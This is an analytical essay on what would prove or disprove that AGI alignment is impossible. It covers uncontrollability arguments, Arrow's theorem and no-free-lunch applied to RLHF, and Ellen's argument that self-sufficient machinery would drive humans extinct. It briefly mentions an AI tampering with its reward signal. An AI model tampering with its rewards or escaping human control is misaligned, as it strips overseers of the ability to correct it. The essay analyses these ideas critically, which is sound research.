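# What would count as proof or disproof that AGI alignment is impossible

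## The claim that alignment is impossible, and its different versions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can act competently across many domains. It is aligned if it does what a stated target requires. The target might be its designers' intentions, the values of people in general, or simply human survival. A system can meet one target and miss another, so a claim about alignment is unclear until someone specifies the target. Most alignment research assumes the problem can be solved. A few writers disagree, but they do not all claim that the same thing is impossible.

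Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they spend resources on it, and that nobody had done so for the control of AI. He concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "safer AI", never AI that is safe with 100 per cent certainty. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go further, arguing that selection will push machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without human help to make its surroundings fit for machines and unfit for life. Ellen has suggested that trying to build long-term safe AGI may be like trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

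Others have asked for a proof without claiming to have one. A writer on an online forum for alignment researchers proposed a ten-million-dollar prize for a proof that alignment is impossible, arguing that the money would be spent only if someone produced one. The writer compared such a proof to the Manhattan Project physicists' calculation of whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They found that it would not. If it would have, the writer argued, the Trinity test of July 1945 would have killed everyone had nobody done the calculation, but a result that anyone could check would have given governments reason to lock up uranium, watch for enrichment plants and punish anyone who tried to build a bomb.

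The physicists, however, knew they had to compute whether burning air would release energy faster than it lost it. There is no agreed quantity to compute for AGI, and this caused confusion almost immediately in the replies to the post. One reader offered a counterexample in which the most intelligent and moral people are simulated at 10,000 times human speed. The writer granted that some aligned systems are possible, such as a working thermostat, but wanted a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment at every higher level of intelligence. People use "alignment is impossible" to mean either this or that no aligned system can exist, and the reader's counterexample, even if it works, addresses only the claim that none can exist.

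### Theorems, laws and plausible arguments

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "impossible". A theorem's conclusion follows without exception from its stated axioms and definitions, but applying it to a real machine requires an application premise, the assumption that the machine fits those definitions. Another reader of the forum post expected disputes over this premise, predicting that the head of an AI company, confronted with a proof, would reply that one of the proof's assumptions did not hold for the company's product and that another was science fiction.

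An empirical law rests on observation rather than on axioms alone. Perpetual motion is impossible under the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists drew from a great many observations and which cover every machine, whatever its design. A new observation could in principle overturn these laws, but nobody expects one. If an equally strong law ruled out aligned AGI, it would be nearly as conclusive as a theorem.

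A plausible argument gives reasons for its conclusion but leaves gaps, usually because it covers only the methods its author has thought of. In *The physicists and the wagon*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tells a story about physicists who announce a proof that nobody can pull a wagon through a forest with fewer than five oxen. Their proof is based on the strength of a typical ox, the weight of a typical wagon and the size of every forest within thirty miles. Some computer scientists then ask about an ox the size of a brontosaurus, and about ways of pulling wagons without oxen. The same two questions apply to an argument that no existing training method yields an aligned AGI.

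Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, noticed that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". He added, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. He also wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that people who call something impossible do not usually have a strict proof in mind.

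### Five versions of the claim

Claims that alignment is impossible differ mainly in what they quantify over, so it helps to include words like "every" and "no" when stating them.

- The existence version: every AGI that could possibly exist, of whatever design, misses the named target.
- The construction version: every procedure that people could carry out, however long they had to find it, fails to produce an AGI that meets the target, even if such an AGI is possible.
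- The certification version: for every AGI, nobody can establish that it meets the target (the single-system form); or else no one method gives the right verdict on every AGI (the all-systems form).
- The guarantee version: for every ceiling that a reasonable person would accept, there is no valid argument that the long-run chance of AGI causing human extinction stays below it.
- The convergence version: for every AGI that persists in some form, and for every probability short of certainty, there comes a time after which the chance that it has caused human extinction is higher than that probability.

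Ellen calls the guarantee version "uncontainability", which can be confusing because Yampolskiy had already used the word for the failure to confine an AI's actions to a box. Ellen also talks about keeping the risk below "some reasonable chance percentage X" but doesn't specify X. The value matters because an argument might show that nobody can promise a risk below one in a million without showing that nobody can promise one below one in ten.

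| Version | What would prove it | What would refute it | What it implies or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A derivation, from premises true of every possible AGI, that it misses the target | One AGI that meets the target, or a sound demonstration that one could exist | Implies the construction version and the single-system form of certification; rules out the all-systems form. Implies the guarantee and convergence versions if the target is human survival; otherwise leaves both open |
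| Construction | A demonstration that every procedure open to people fails | One procedure that people can carry out and that yields an aligned AGI | Leaves the existence version open, and with it the status of any AGI that people could not build |
| Certification, single-system form | A demonstration that, for each AGI, everything people could learn about it is compatible with its missing the target | A sound demonstration, for one AGI, that it meets the target | Leaves the existence and construction versions open: people might build an aligned AGI and never know |
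| Certification, all-systems form | A demonstration that a method right about every AGI would also solve a problem that no method can solve | One method that gives the right verdict on every AGI | Rules out the existence version; leaves the others open, including the single-system form |
| Guarantee | A demonstration that any argument for an acceptable ceiling needs a premise that nobody can establish | One valid argument, from true premises, for one acceptable ceiling | Leaves the existence, construction and convergence versions open: a risk that nobody can bound may still be small |
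| Convergence | A derivation that, for any AGI that persists, the chance of surviving it shrinks towards zero | One possible AGI that persists while the total chance of extinction stays below some figure short of certainty | Implies the guarantee version for any AGI that persists. Implies the existence version only for persisting AGIs and only if the target is human survival |

The existence version and the all-systems form of certification exclude each other. If every AGI is misaligned, a method that always answers "not aligned" is always right. So a proof that no general method can tell aligned AGIs from the rest also proves that not every AGI is misaligned. A writer who cites both results in support of one conclusion needs to state that conclusion.

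The convergence version depends on how quickly the risk of catastrophe falls over time. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in each century, for ever, the probability that it eventually happens approaches certainty. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves each century, the total probability never reaches 2 per cent. Showing that there is always some risk is therefore not enough to establish convergence. Defenders of this version also need a reason why the risk does not fall fast enough to keep the total probability below certainty.

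Yudkowsky criticises the existence version in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. Someone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible mind design and every possible optimisation process, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky remarks that the claim even covers human beings, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer.

The existence version can still be true, and easy to prove, if the target is demanding enough. Yampolskiy imagines an AI under "explicit control", meaning it carries out every command nearly literally, and gives it the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so no system can carry out every conceivable order. The proof is sound, but a human servant would fail in the same way, and the difficulty disappears once the target excludes self-contradictory orders. Yampolskiy's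 larger conclusion, that people cannot have both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, is closer to the certification and guarantee versions.

He also reproduces a theorem by Dustin Juliano that "the global control problem" has no solution. Roughly, the proof supposes that someone takes an advanced AI that has been proven safe, extracts its program, removes the safety measures, and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. If the argument works, people cannot ensure that every AGI is aligned. This conclusion is easy to confuse with the existence version, which claims that every AGI is misaligned, but Juliano's argument starts from a safe AI.

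### What a proof would have to contain

Yudkowsky wrote down a specification early on, in a message of 5 March 2006 to SL4, a mailing list, under the heading "Proving the Impossibility of Stable Goal Systems". Yampolskiy quotes it. An impossibility proof, on this account, would have to establish one of two things:

1. An AI cannot copy itself onto new hardware, or modify itself on its present hardware, with knowable stability of the system that determines what it is trying to accomplish, and with a low, bounded chance of failure accumulated over many rounds.
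2. Nobody can tie the AI's decision function, knowably, stably and with the same low chance of failure, to the consequences that its programmers were aiming at, as the AI represents them in a model of the world that changes while it learns.

An impossibility proof could concern either goals that drift as the AI rewrites itself or goals that never attach to the right things in the world. Anyone who wants to build such a system faces a demanding standard for accumulated failure. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of spoiling the goals, the chance that at least one of n rewrites does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, a thousand rewrites give about 63 per cent. To stay under 1 per cent over a million rewrites, p has to be about one in a hundred million. An impossibility proof would have to rule out every design that gets p that low, as well as designs in which p shrinks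 from one rewrite to the next or the AI stops rewriting itself.

Because Yudkowsky's specification uses the word "knowable", a proof could satisfy it even if some AI would in fact keep its goals through a million rewrites, as long as nobody could know that it would. The proof he specified in 2006 would therefore establish something like the certification or guarantee version and leave the existence version undecided.

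Ellen's specification has three steps. The first is to define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe" so that the definitions correspond to things people can observe. The second is to state the rules that a physical system of this kind must obey, either by definition or as empirically tested laws. The third is to reason step by step to see whether controlling the AGI contradicts its staying safe. Ellen is rightly strict about the first step, because an argument that switches between meanings proves nothing. For example, "staying safe" could mean that an AGI optimises its outputs towards not killing anyone, or that it does not cause the deaths of all humans. An AGI could meet the first definition and fail the second through side effects that nobody monitors.

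This is a proof by contradiction whose premises include some physics. A critic can dispute the rules, or the application premise that real AGIs obey them. A critic can also dispute the derivation by finding a counter-model, a consistent case in which all the rules hold and the AGI stays safe. A single counter-model shows that the contradiction does not follow. Ellen left formal reasoning out of the text that sets out these steps, so the steps describe a proof but do not yet supply it.

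The outcome would also depend on how "to stay safe" is defined. Ellen considers defining it as a guaranteed upper bound on the chance that AGI, in the long term, removes some condition that organic life needs. Under that definition, a contradiction would establish only the guarantee version of the claim. Ellen thinks this would be reason enough, by the precautionary principle, never to come near building AGI. Ellen presents convergence as a separate, stronger claim that needs its own argument.

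### Very hard, and not solvable in time

None of the five versions includes a deadline, but much of the pessimism about alignment does. Yudkowsky is the clearest case. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, but he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. Near the beginning of the edition on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, he writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He says that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to neural networks, which for decades mostly used a complicated and fragile function called the sigmoid, until researchers switched to max(x, 0), which is much simpler and worked far better.

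He would also settle for less than perfection, accepting a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem is lethal because people have to succeed on the first try with a system capable of killing them, and before other developers catch up. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to.

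"Very hard" describes how much work a problem needs, while "not solvable in time" compares that work with a deadline. Whether a problem can be solved in time therefore depends on the deadline as well as the difficulty. In a 2016 talk that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about alignment if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing. The researcher Jessica Taylor also included a time limit in her 2017 forecast, a snap judgement that humanity had about a 1 per cent chance of managing to align a fully automated, self-maintaining AI within twenty years.

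Of the five versions, the construction version is closest to Yudkowsky's claim, but it covers every procedure people could ever find. His claim covers only the procedures they will have found and got working by the first critical try. A proof of the construction version would therefore prove him right, but he could be right even if that version is false. For example, if the textbook turned up a century too late, it would refute the construction version but not his forecast.

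Slow progress is a good reason to doubt that a solution will come in time, but a much weaker reason to think that none exists. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, holds that early failures are little evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility. Ellen is less reassured. On one reading he offers, two decades of work have uncovered new sub-problems and at best partial solutions to them. But he grants that history has examples on both sides. Inventors failed for centuries to build flying machines, which proved possible, and perpetual motion machines, which are impossible.

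## How formal impossibility theorems work: Arrow and no free lunch

Ellen's specification requires definitions, rules and a derivation that ends in a contradiction. Arrow's theorem, about combining people's preferences, and the no-free-lunch theorem, about search, already have this form, and writers on the limits of AI cite both. Readers can check small cases of each by hand, which makes it fairly easy to see what each premise contributes and what happens without it.

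### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1950. It concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of some options into one social ranking. According to the theorem, no such rule can satisfy all of the following conditions.

1. There are at least three options.
2. The number of voters is finite.
3. Unrestricted preferences: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
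4. Complete and transitive output: the social ranking compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie, and if it places A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it places A at least as high as C.
5. Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks A above B, so does the social ranking.
6. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
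7. No dictator: there is no voter whose preferences the social ranking always follows.

Majority voting works well when there are only two options. With three, it can fail in a way that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority therefore places A above B, B above C and C above A. This cycle violates condition 4, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

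Other rules avoid the cycle but break a different condition. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one point for each voter who ranks it second. It always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. If the two voters change their ranking to B, A, C, then A overtakes B by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

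Arrow's theorem covers every rule, including those nobody has thought of. The physicists in Aaronson's story about the oxen could not claim this.

### How the proof works

A coalition of voters is decisive for A over B if the social ranking places A above B whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The coalition of all voters is decisive for every pair of options, by weak Pareto. The proof shows that smaller and smaller coalitions are decisive too.

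Suppose first that the members of a coalition prefer A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the social ranking places A above B. Now let the members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B first, with A and C below it in any order. The social ranking still places A above B, because nobody's preference between those two has changed. It places B above C by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers B to C, so it places A above C by transitivity. By independence, this result can depend only on preferences between A and C, and outside the coalition these could be anything. So the coalition is decisive for A over C. Similar arguments with the options switched around show that it is decisive for every pair.

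Next, we split any decisive coalition with at least two members into a left part and a right part. We give everyone Condorcet's rankings: the left part ranks A, B, C, the right part ranks B, C, A, and all other voters rank C, A, B. The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the social ranking places B above C. If it also places A above C, which only the left part prefers, then the left part is decisive for every pair by the previous argument. Otherwise, C is at least as high as A, so B is above A. Only the right part prefers B to A, so the right part is decisive by the same argument.

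Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive. If the number of voters is finite, repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive voter, who is a dictator. The shrinking need not end when there are infinitely many voters, and rules without a dictator do exist in that case. The proof also needs a third option, and it needs unrestricted preferences so that the voters can have Condorcet's rankings.

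### What becomes possible without a premise

Unrestricted preferences are perhaps the easiest premise to doubt. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high taxes, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a transitive ranking.

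Any two majorities share at least one voter. If majority voting produced a cycle with A above B, B above C and C above A, some voter would belong to both the majority that prefers C to A and the majority that prefers A to B, and would therefore rank B last. By the same reasoning, some voter would rank A last and another would rank C last. But nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last, so such preferences cannot produce a cycle. Majority voting on single-peaked preferences therefore satisfies Arrow's other conditions, which shows that those conditions are consistent by themselves.

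Another way to avoid the impossibility is to use more information than rankings contain. Suppose each number below measures how much a voter would benefit from an option, on a scale that means the same for everyone.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 11 |

These voters have the same rankings as Condorcet's, but adding up their numbers gives a transitive ranking. If voter 2's numbers were all ten times as large, B would win instead, so anyone who adds the numbers on a common scale has to justify treating one person's unit of benefit as equal to another's.

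In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding up individual utilities, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out in the context of AI. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences satisfy them too and treat people alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because its premises let the rule use utilities as well as rankings.

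### Arrow's theorem in arguments about AI

People disagree about what AI systems should do, so aligning AI with "human values" involves combining their preferences. Yampolskiy uses Arrow's theorem to argue that AI is uncontrollable, quoting the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who wrote that there is "no satisfactory way" to compute society's preference ordering from an election. "Satisfactory" here means meeting the conditions listed above, so someone willing to give up one of them has no reason to accept the conclusion.

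In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) warns that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems, and relies instead on theorems from population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. Those theorems show that several attractive principles together imply a cycle of futures, each better than the next, which no objective function can rank.

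Eckersley's response is to make the AI uncertain about its objective, so that it assigns probabilities to complete rankings of the futures. Every ranking violates at least one step of the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each step add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step is therefore violated with a probability of at least 1/n, which is 20 per cent for a cycle of five steps. This limits how confidently an AI can follow all the principles at once. Eckersley's subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function", is design advice, which would be pointless if no design could work.

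More recent work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that scores each response to predict those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Numerical scores always yield a transitive ranking, but majority preferences may not. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the population's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. It also shows that any cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to check for those.

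Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a case with the same proportions as Condorcet's example. Two thirds of judgements favour response 1 over response 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. In the usual statistical model, the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The odds are 2 to 1 each time, so each difference has to be log 2, or about 0.69, and the three differences have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But each score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is always zero, and no set of scores can fit these judgements.

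The proof is sound, but it rules out only a perfect fit to all three comparisons. Dong and colleagues note that a reward model represents each response as a list of features and must give the same score to responses whose features match. Using few features loses distinctions that people care about, while using many leaves more cycles that no scores can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and three real sets of preferences, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This turns the impossibility into a trade-off, although giving two responses the same score only hides the disagreement about which is better.

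How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Dong and colleagues cite a result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Any such result depends on how preferences are assumed to vary between people, and the number of responses also matters. If everyone agrees, there is no chance of a cycle. If there are three responses and every ranking is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 18 with three voters and only about 9 per cent with a very large electorate.

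RLHF does produce a ranking even when there is a cycle, so it must break one of Arrow's conditions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that it breaks independence, because with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the usual training objective ranks responses by their Borda counts. Adding several paraphrases of one answer can therefore change the scores of other answers. Researchers can correct for this by giving less weight to responses that have many near-copies, but somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity.

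Real reward models do have restricted scores, and they can also violate weak Pareto. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that for a broad family of training objectives, there are cases where every annotator prefers one response but the reward model scores the other higher. The result covers only that family. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that reweighting the usual objective restores agreement with unanimous preferences.

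Developers can also stop asking for a single ranking. In Condorcet's example, if a system picks each of the three responses with probability one third, no other response or mixture of responses beats it on average in a majority comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe this method, known as a maximal lottery, and versions of it for training language models. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions a more modest alternative, which is to keep every response except those to which people unanimously prefer some other response. In Condorcet's example that keeps all three responses, so it leaves the choice open.

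It is also unclear whether Arrow's framework fits AI training. Voters choose from a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses and changes as developers collect data. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Arrow-style impossibilities as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Some researchers have tried to close the gap with further theorems. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) considers a developer who sees only a sample of people's preferences and a model that can express only some combinations of rankings. He proves that an Arrow-like impossibility still arises when those limits have a certain cyclic structure. He argues separately that this structure is a "useful abstraction" for AI models, whose tendencies are often less clear-cut than his definitions require.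 *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem connecting a model's parameters to its effects on people's welfare, so that results about one kind of voting carry over to AI. The theorem also leads to positive results, including rules that give nobody an incentive to misreport their preferences.

If "aligned" means producing a social ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions, no AGI can be aligned, for the same reason that no parliament can. The theorem doesn't rule out other targets. An AI that serves one user has no votes to combine. And if everyone ranks human survival above extinction, weak Pareto, one of Arrow's conditions, requires the social ranking to do the same, so the theorem gives no reason to think survival is an impossible target.

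### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published their no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation in 1997. Imagine an algorithm looking for the highest value of an unknown function. It examines one point at a time and may use the values it has found to decide where to look next. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are finitely many points and finitely many possible values.
- The function stays the same during the search.
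- The algorithm never examines the same point twice.
- Performance depends only on the values found, and not, for example, on computing time.
- Every possible function is equally likely.

Under these assumptions, all algorithms perform equally well on average after any given number of looks.

The smallest interesting case has three points, a, b and c, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which gives eight functions. The table shows the best value that each of three searches finds in two evaluations.

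| Values at a, b, c | a, then b | c, then b | a, then c if a is 0, or b if a is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 6/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |

Each search fails on two functions, though not the same two. Any other search that looks at two different points has the same average, because exactly two of the eight functions produce each possible result (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1), whichever points it chooses. An algorithm that looked at the same point twice would average only 4/8, which is why the theorem excludes repeats. The same counting works for larger cases. With N points and k possible values, any particular sequence of m observations at different points fits exactly k^(N − m) functions.

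Now suppose that values never fall from a to b to c, and that the four functions with this property are equally likely: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. A searcher who looks at a and then b finds a 1 in two of the four cases, while one who looks at c and then b finds a 1 in three. The two searches no longer tie because the functions share a pattern that a searcher can exploit.

The searches can still tie when the probabilities are unequal. If exactly one of the three points has the value 1, and it is equally likely to be any of them, all three searches in the table succeed two times out of three. They tie because swapping the labels of the points does not change the probabilities. An algorithm can beat blind search only if there is some reason to expect a higher value at one point than at another.

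### How reasonable is the equal-likelihood premise?

The premise that every function is equally likely is a very strong assumption, though it may look like a neutral way of admitting ignorance. Suppose a searcher has found a 1 at a and a 1 at b. Two functions remain, one with 0 at c and one with 1, and they are still equally likely. However many points the searcher examines, the results give no information about the rest, whether the searcher is a human or a machine.

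The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) connects the no-free-lunch theorems to David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify predictions. Citing a 2018 article by Lauc in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy*, it describes the theorems as a formal version of Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" things, roughly, as those that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so anyone who predicts that the next will be green is relying on something besides the data.

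Learning theorists have responded by looking for settings in which some algorithms are better than others. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite work by Auger and Teytaud on searching continuous spaces, and Wolpert and Macready's own later work on coevolution, where candidates compete against one another. They also quote a slogan that sums up the lesson many draw: "there is no learning without bias, there is no learning without knowledge". "Bias" here means any prior tendency to expect some patterns over others.

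One result about AI safety works in a similar way. An AI that learns from rewards can go wrong if the reward signal is corrupt, perhaps because a sensor fails or the AI tampers with the signal. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a proof that this problem has no solution without simplifying assumptions, and add that the right assumptions, with enough cross-checking of rewards, prevent it. So anyone who uses the result to argue that alignment is impossible has to argue that those assumptions fail in practice. Citing the theorem isn't enough, because the same reasoning, also without simplifying assumptions, would show that people cannot learn whether to trust one another.

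### What a proof assistant can check

An impossibility claim about AGI should therefore meet the same standard as these theorems, with listed premises, an inference that other people can check, and a separate argument that the formal result applies to AGI.

A computer can check the inference. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. In 2009, Tang and Lin used a computer in a different way to prove Arrow's theorem. They reduced it to the case of two voters and three options, which has only 36 combinations of rankings, and had a computer check that case.

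Checking proofs in Lean matters more as AI systems begin to write them. Hollender and Kraiczy used OpenAI's GPT-6 to complete the proof of a counterexample when they revised their paper. Lean can catch gaps that a referee might miss. It can also list the axioms a proof depends on, so readers can spot a premise that somebody added as an axiom without saying so.

Lean does not check whether the definitions fit the world. If "aligned" were defined as obeying every conceivable order, including Yampolskiy's "Disobey!", a correct proof that no AI can be aligned would pass Lean's check. Similarly, a proof about search could pass with a definition of "average performance" that assumes all possible problems are equally likely. Finding out whether that assumption holds for real problems requires studying them.

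### Hidden assumptions in results about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than forty results relevant to AI and sorts them into five categories by the mechanism that causes the impossibility:

- Deduction: no formal system or program can settle every question of some kind. Rice's theorem, about what programs can determine about other programs, belongs here.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce identical data, so more data does not help. For instance, a person's behaviour alone cannot separate their preferences from their mistakes in pursuing them.
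- Induction: limited experience fits many models of the world, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.
- Trade-offs: several desirable properties cannot all hold together, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Intractability: a solution may exist, but finding it takes more time, memory or computing power than anyone has.

The survey also records whether each result has a proof. Arrow's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems do, but some of the results that sound most relevant to AGI have weaker support. Brcic and Yampolskiy also find that certain theorems "are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application". Several of the results they criticise are Yampolskiy's own.

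One of these is the claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman AI will do. According to the survey, the proof depends on an unstated definition of unaligned superhuman intelligence. The proof also doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. The claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible assumes that explanations are mathematical proofs and so have the same limits. But few people who ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis expect a proof. The argument from the order to disobey would rule out even a person's explicit control over themselves.

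Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that a 100 per cent guarantee of safety is impossible because deduction has limits and people don't know the axioms of the physical world. But they hold that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and ask how much assurance would be enough. The guarantee version of the impossibility claim is that even probabilistic guarantees are unattainable, so a theorem that rules out only certainty does not establish it.

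## The verbal argument that a persistent AGI would end life

Landry and Ellen make their case for the convergence version in words, so readers have to find the premises and check the inference themselves. They call the argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, and machines made of silicon and metal need different surroundings from living things. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory, says it is "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that persists and is compatible with biological life.

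Substrate-needs convergence is easily confused with instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources and protect itself because that helps it reach the goal. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen traces instrumental convergence to optimisation inside the machinery and substrate-needs convergence to selection from outside, which requires no plan. He compares this selection to the evolution of feathers, in which small dinosaurs had no motive for turning the hair-like projections on their front legs into something they could glide with.

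### Five premises and a conclusion

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* states the argument most clearly, in a nine-step list. Its writer takes no position on whether the argument is true, and Ellen helped edit the piece. The shorter reconstruction below also draws on Ellen's own posts. It labels each step, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) does for other arguments about AI risk.

1. AGI is self-sufficient learning machinery: artificial parts that learn, act in many domains, and operate, maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. (Definition.)
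2. The parts wear out and the machinery has to replace them. The new parts, and the code that runs on them, differ from the old in ways that nobody can fully foresee. (Empirical claim.)
3. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help to preserve or reproduce them become more common. (This follows if new parts inherit the differences. Whether they do is an empirical claim.)
4. The surroundings that suit machine parts best are unfit for life, and living things cannot hold their ground against the machines. (Empirical claim.)
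5. No control system, however intelligent, can detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the surroundings from drifting that way. (Claim of necessity.)
6. Therefore, for as long as AGI persists, the chance that it has wiped out life approaches certainty. (Conclusion, also a claim of necessity.)

Ellen's definition of AGI would include an economy that had automated itself completely, from the mines to the chip factories, while he placed GPT-4 in a "fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI. Someone who uses "AGI" for a very capable program in a data centre that people build and repair means something different, and the argument does not apply to that program unless it becomes self-sufficient.

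Few people would deny that the parts vary. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* mentions bits flipped by cosmic rays, code that the machinery learns from its inputs, changes in how it assembles hardware, and old components that connect in new ways. New connections matter because they let selection put existing functions to new uses. Ellen's example is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cat urine. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reaches its next host. The rat's far greater capability does not protect it from the parasite.

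Ellen thinks the analogy understates the danger. He argues that a variant that helps machine parts multiply also benefits the rest of the machinery, which therefore would not suppress it. He expects selection to remove human-built safeguards because they hold back reproduction, and compares them to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

The evidence for incompatible needs is mostly about temperature. Chip makers melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and computers run best in the cold, while human bodies have to stay within a narrow range. This shows that machines need lethal conditions somewhere, such as inside a furnace, but people already live in cities that contain furnaces. To threaten everyone, the machinery would have to spread such conditions across the planet, so the premise depends on unchecked growth as well as on chemistry. Ellen himself calls the temperature example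 misleading, because people can measure and control temperature. He puts more weight on innumerable subtler conditions that machine parts would need, but he does not list them.

Ellen mostly writes about human extinction, but other statements of the theory refer to all biological life. That is a much larger claim, since some microbes live near volcanic vents in water hotter than 100 °C.

### Where "tends to" becomes "must"

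In both versions of the argument, the first four premises describe a tendency, and the premise about control turns it into a necessity. In Ellen's short version, selection moves the population of components "toward" effects that meet their needs. A few paragraphs later, he concludes that AGI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". In the nine-step list, selection first favours growth-oriented subsystems. Two steps later, these subsystems replace all others "in increasing proportion".

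Ellen supports that premise by describing what any control system has to do. It must sense the environment, model it, simulate the effects of possible actions, compare those effects with its goal, and act to correct the difference. Every stage is imperfect, since sensors pick up only part of what happens, models simplify, and corrections arrive late. Selection, meanwhile, acts on every physical effect that helps a part persist, whether or not anyone has measured it. He thinks making the system more intelligent doesn't help, because that requires more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components.

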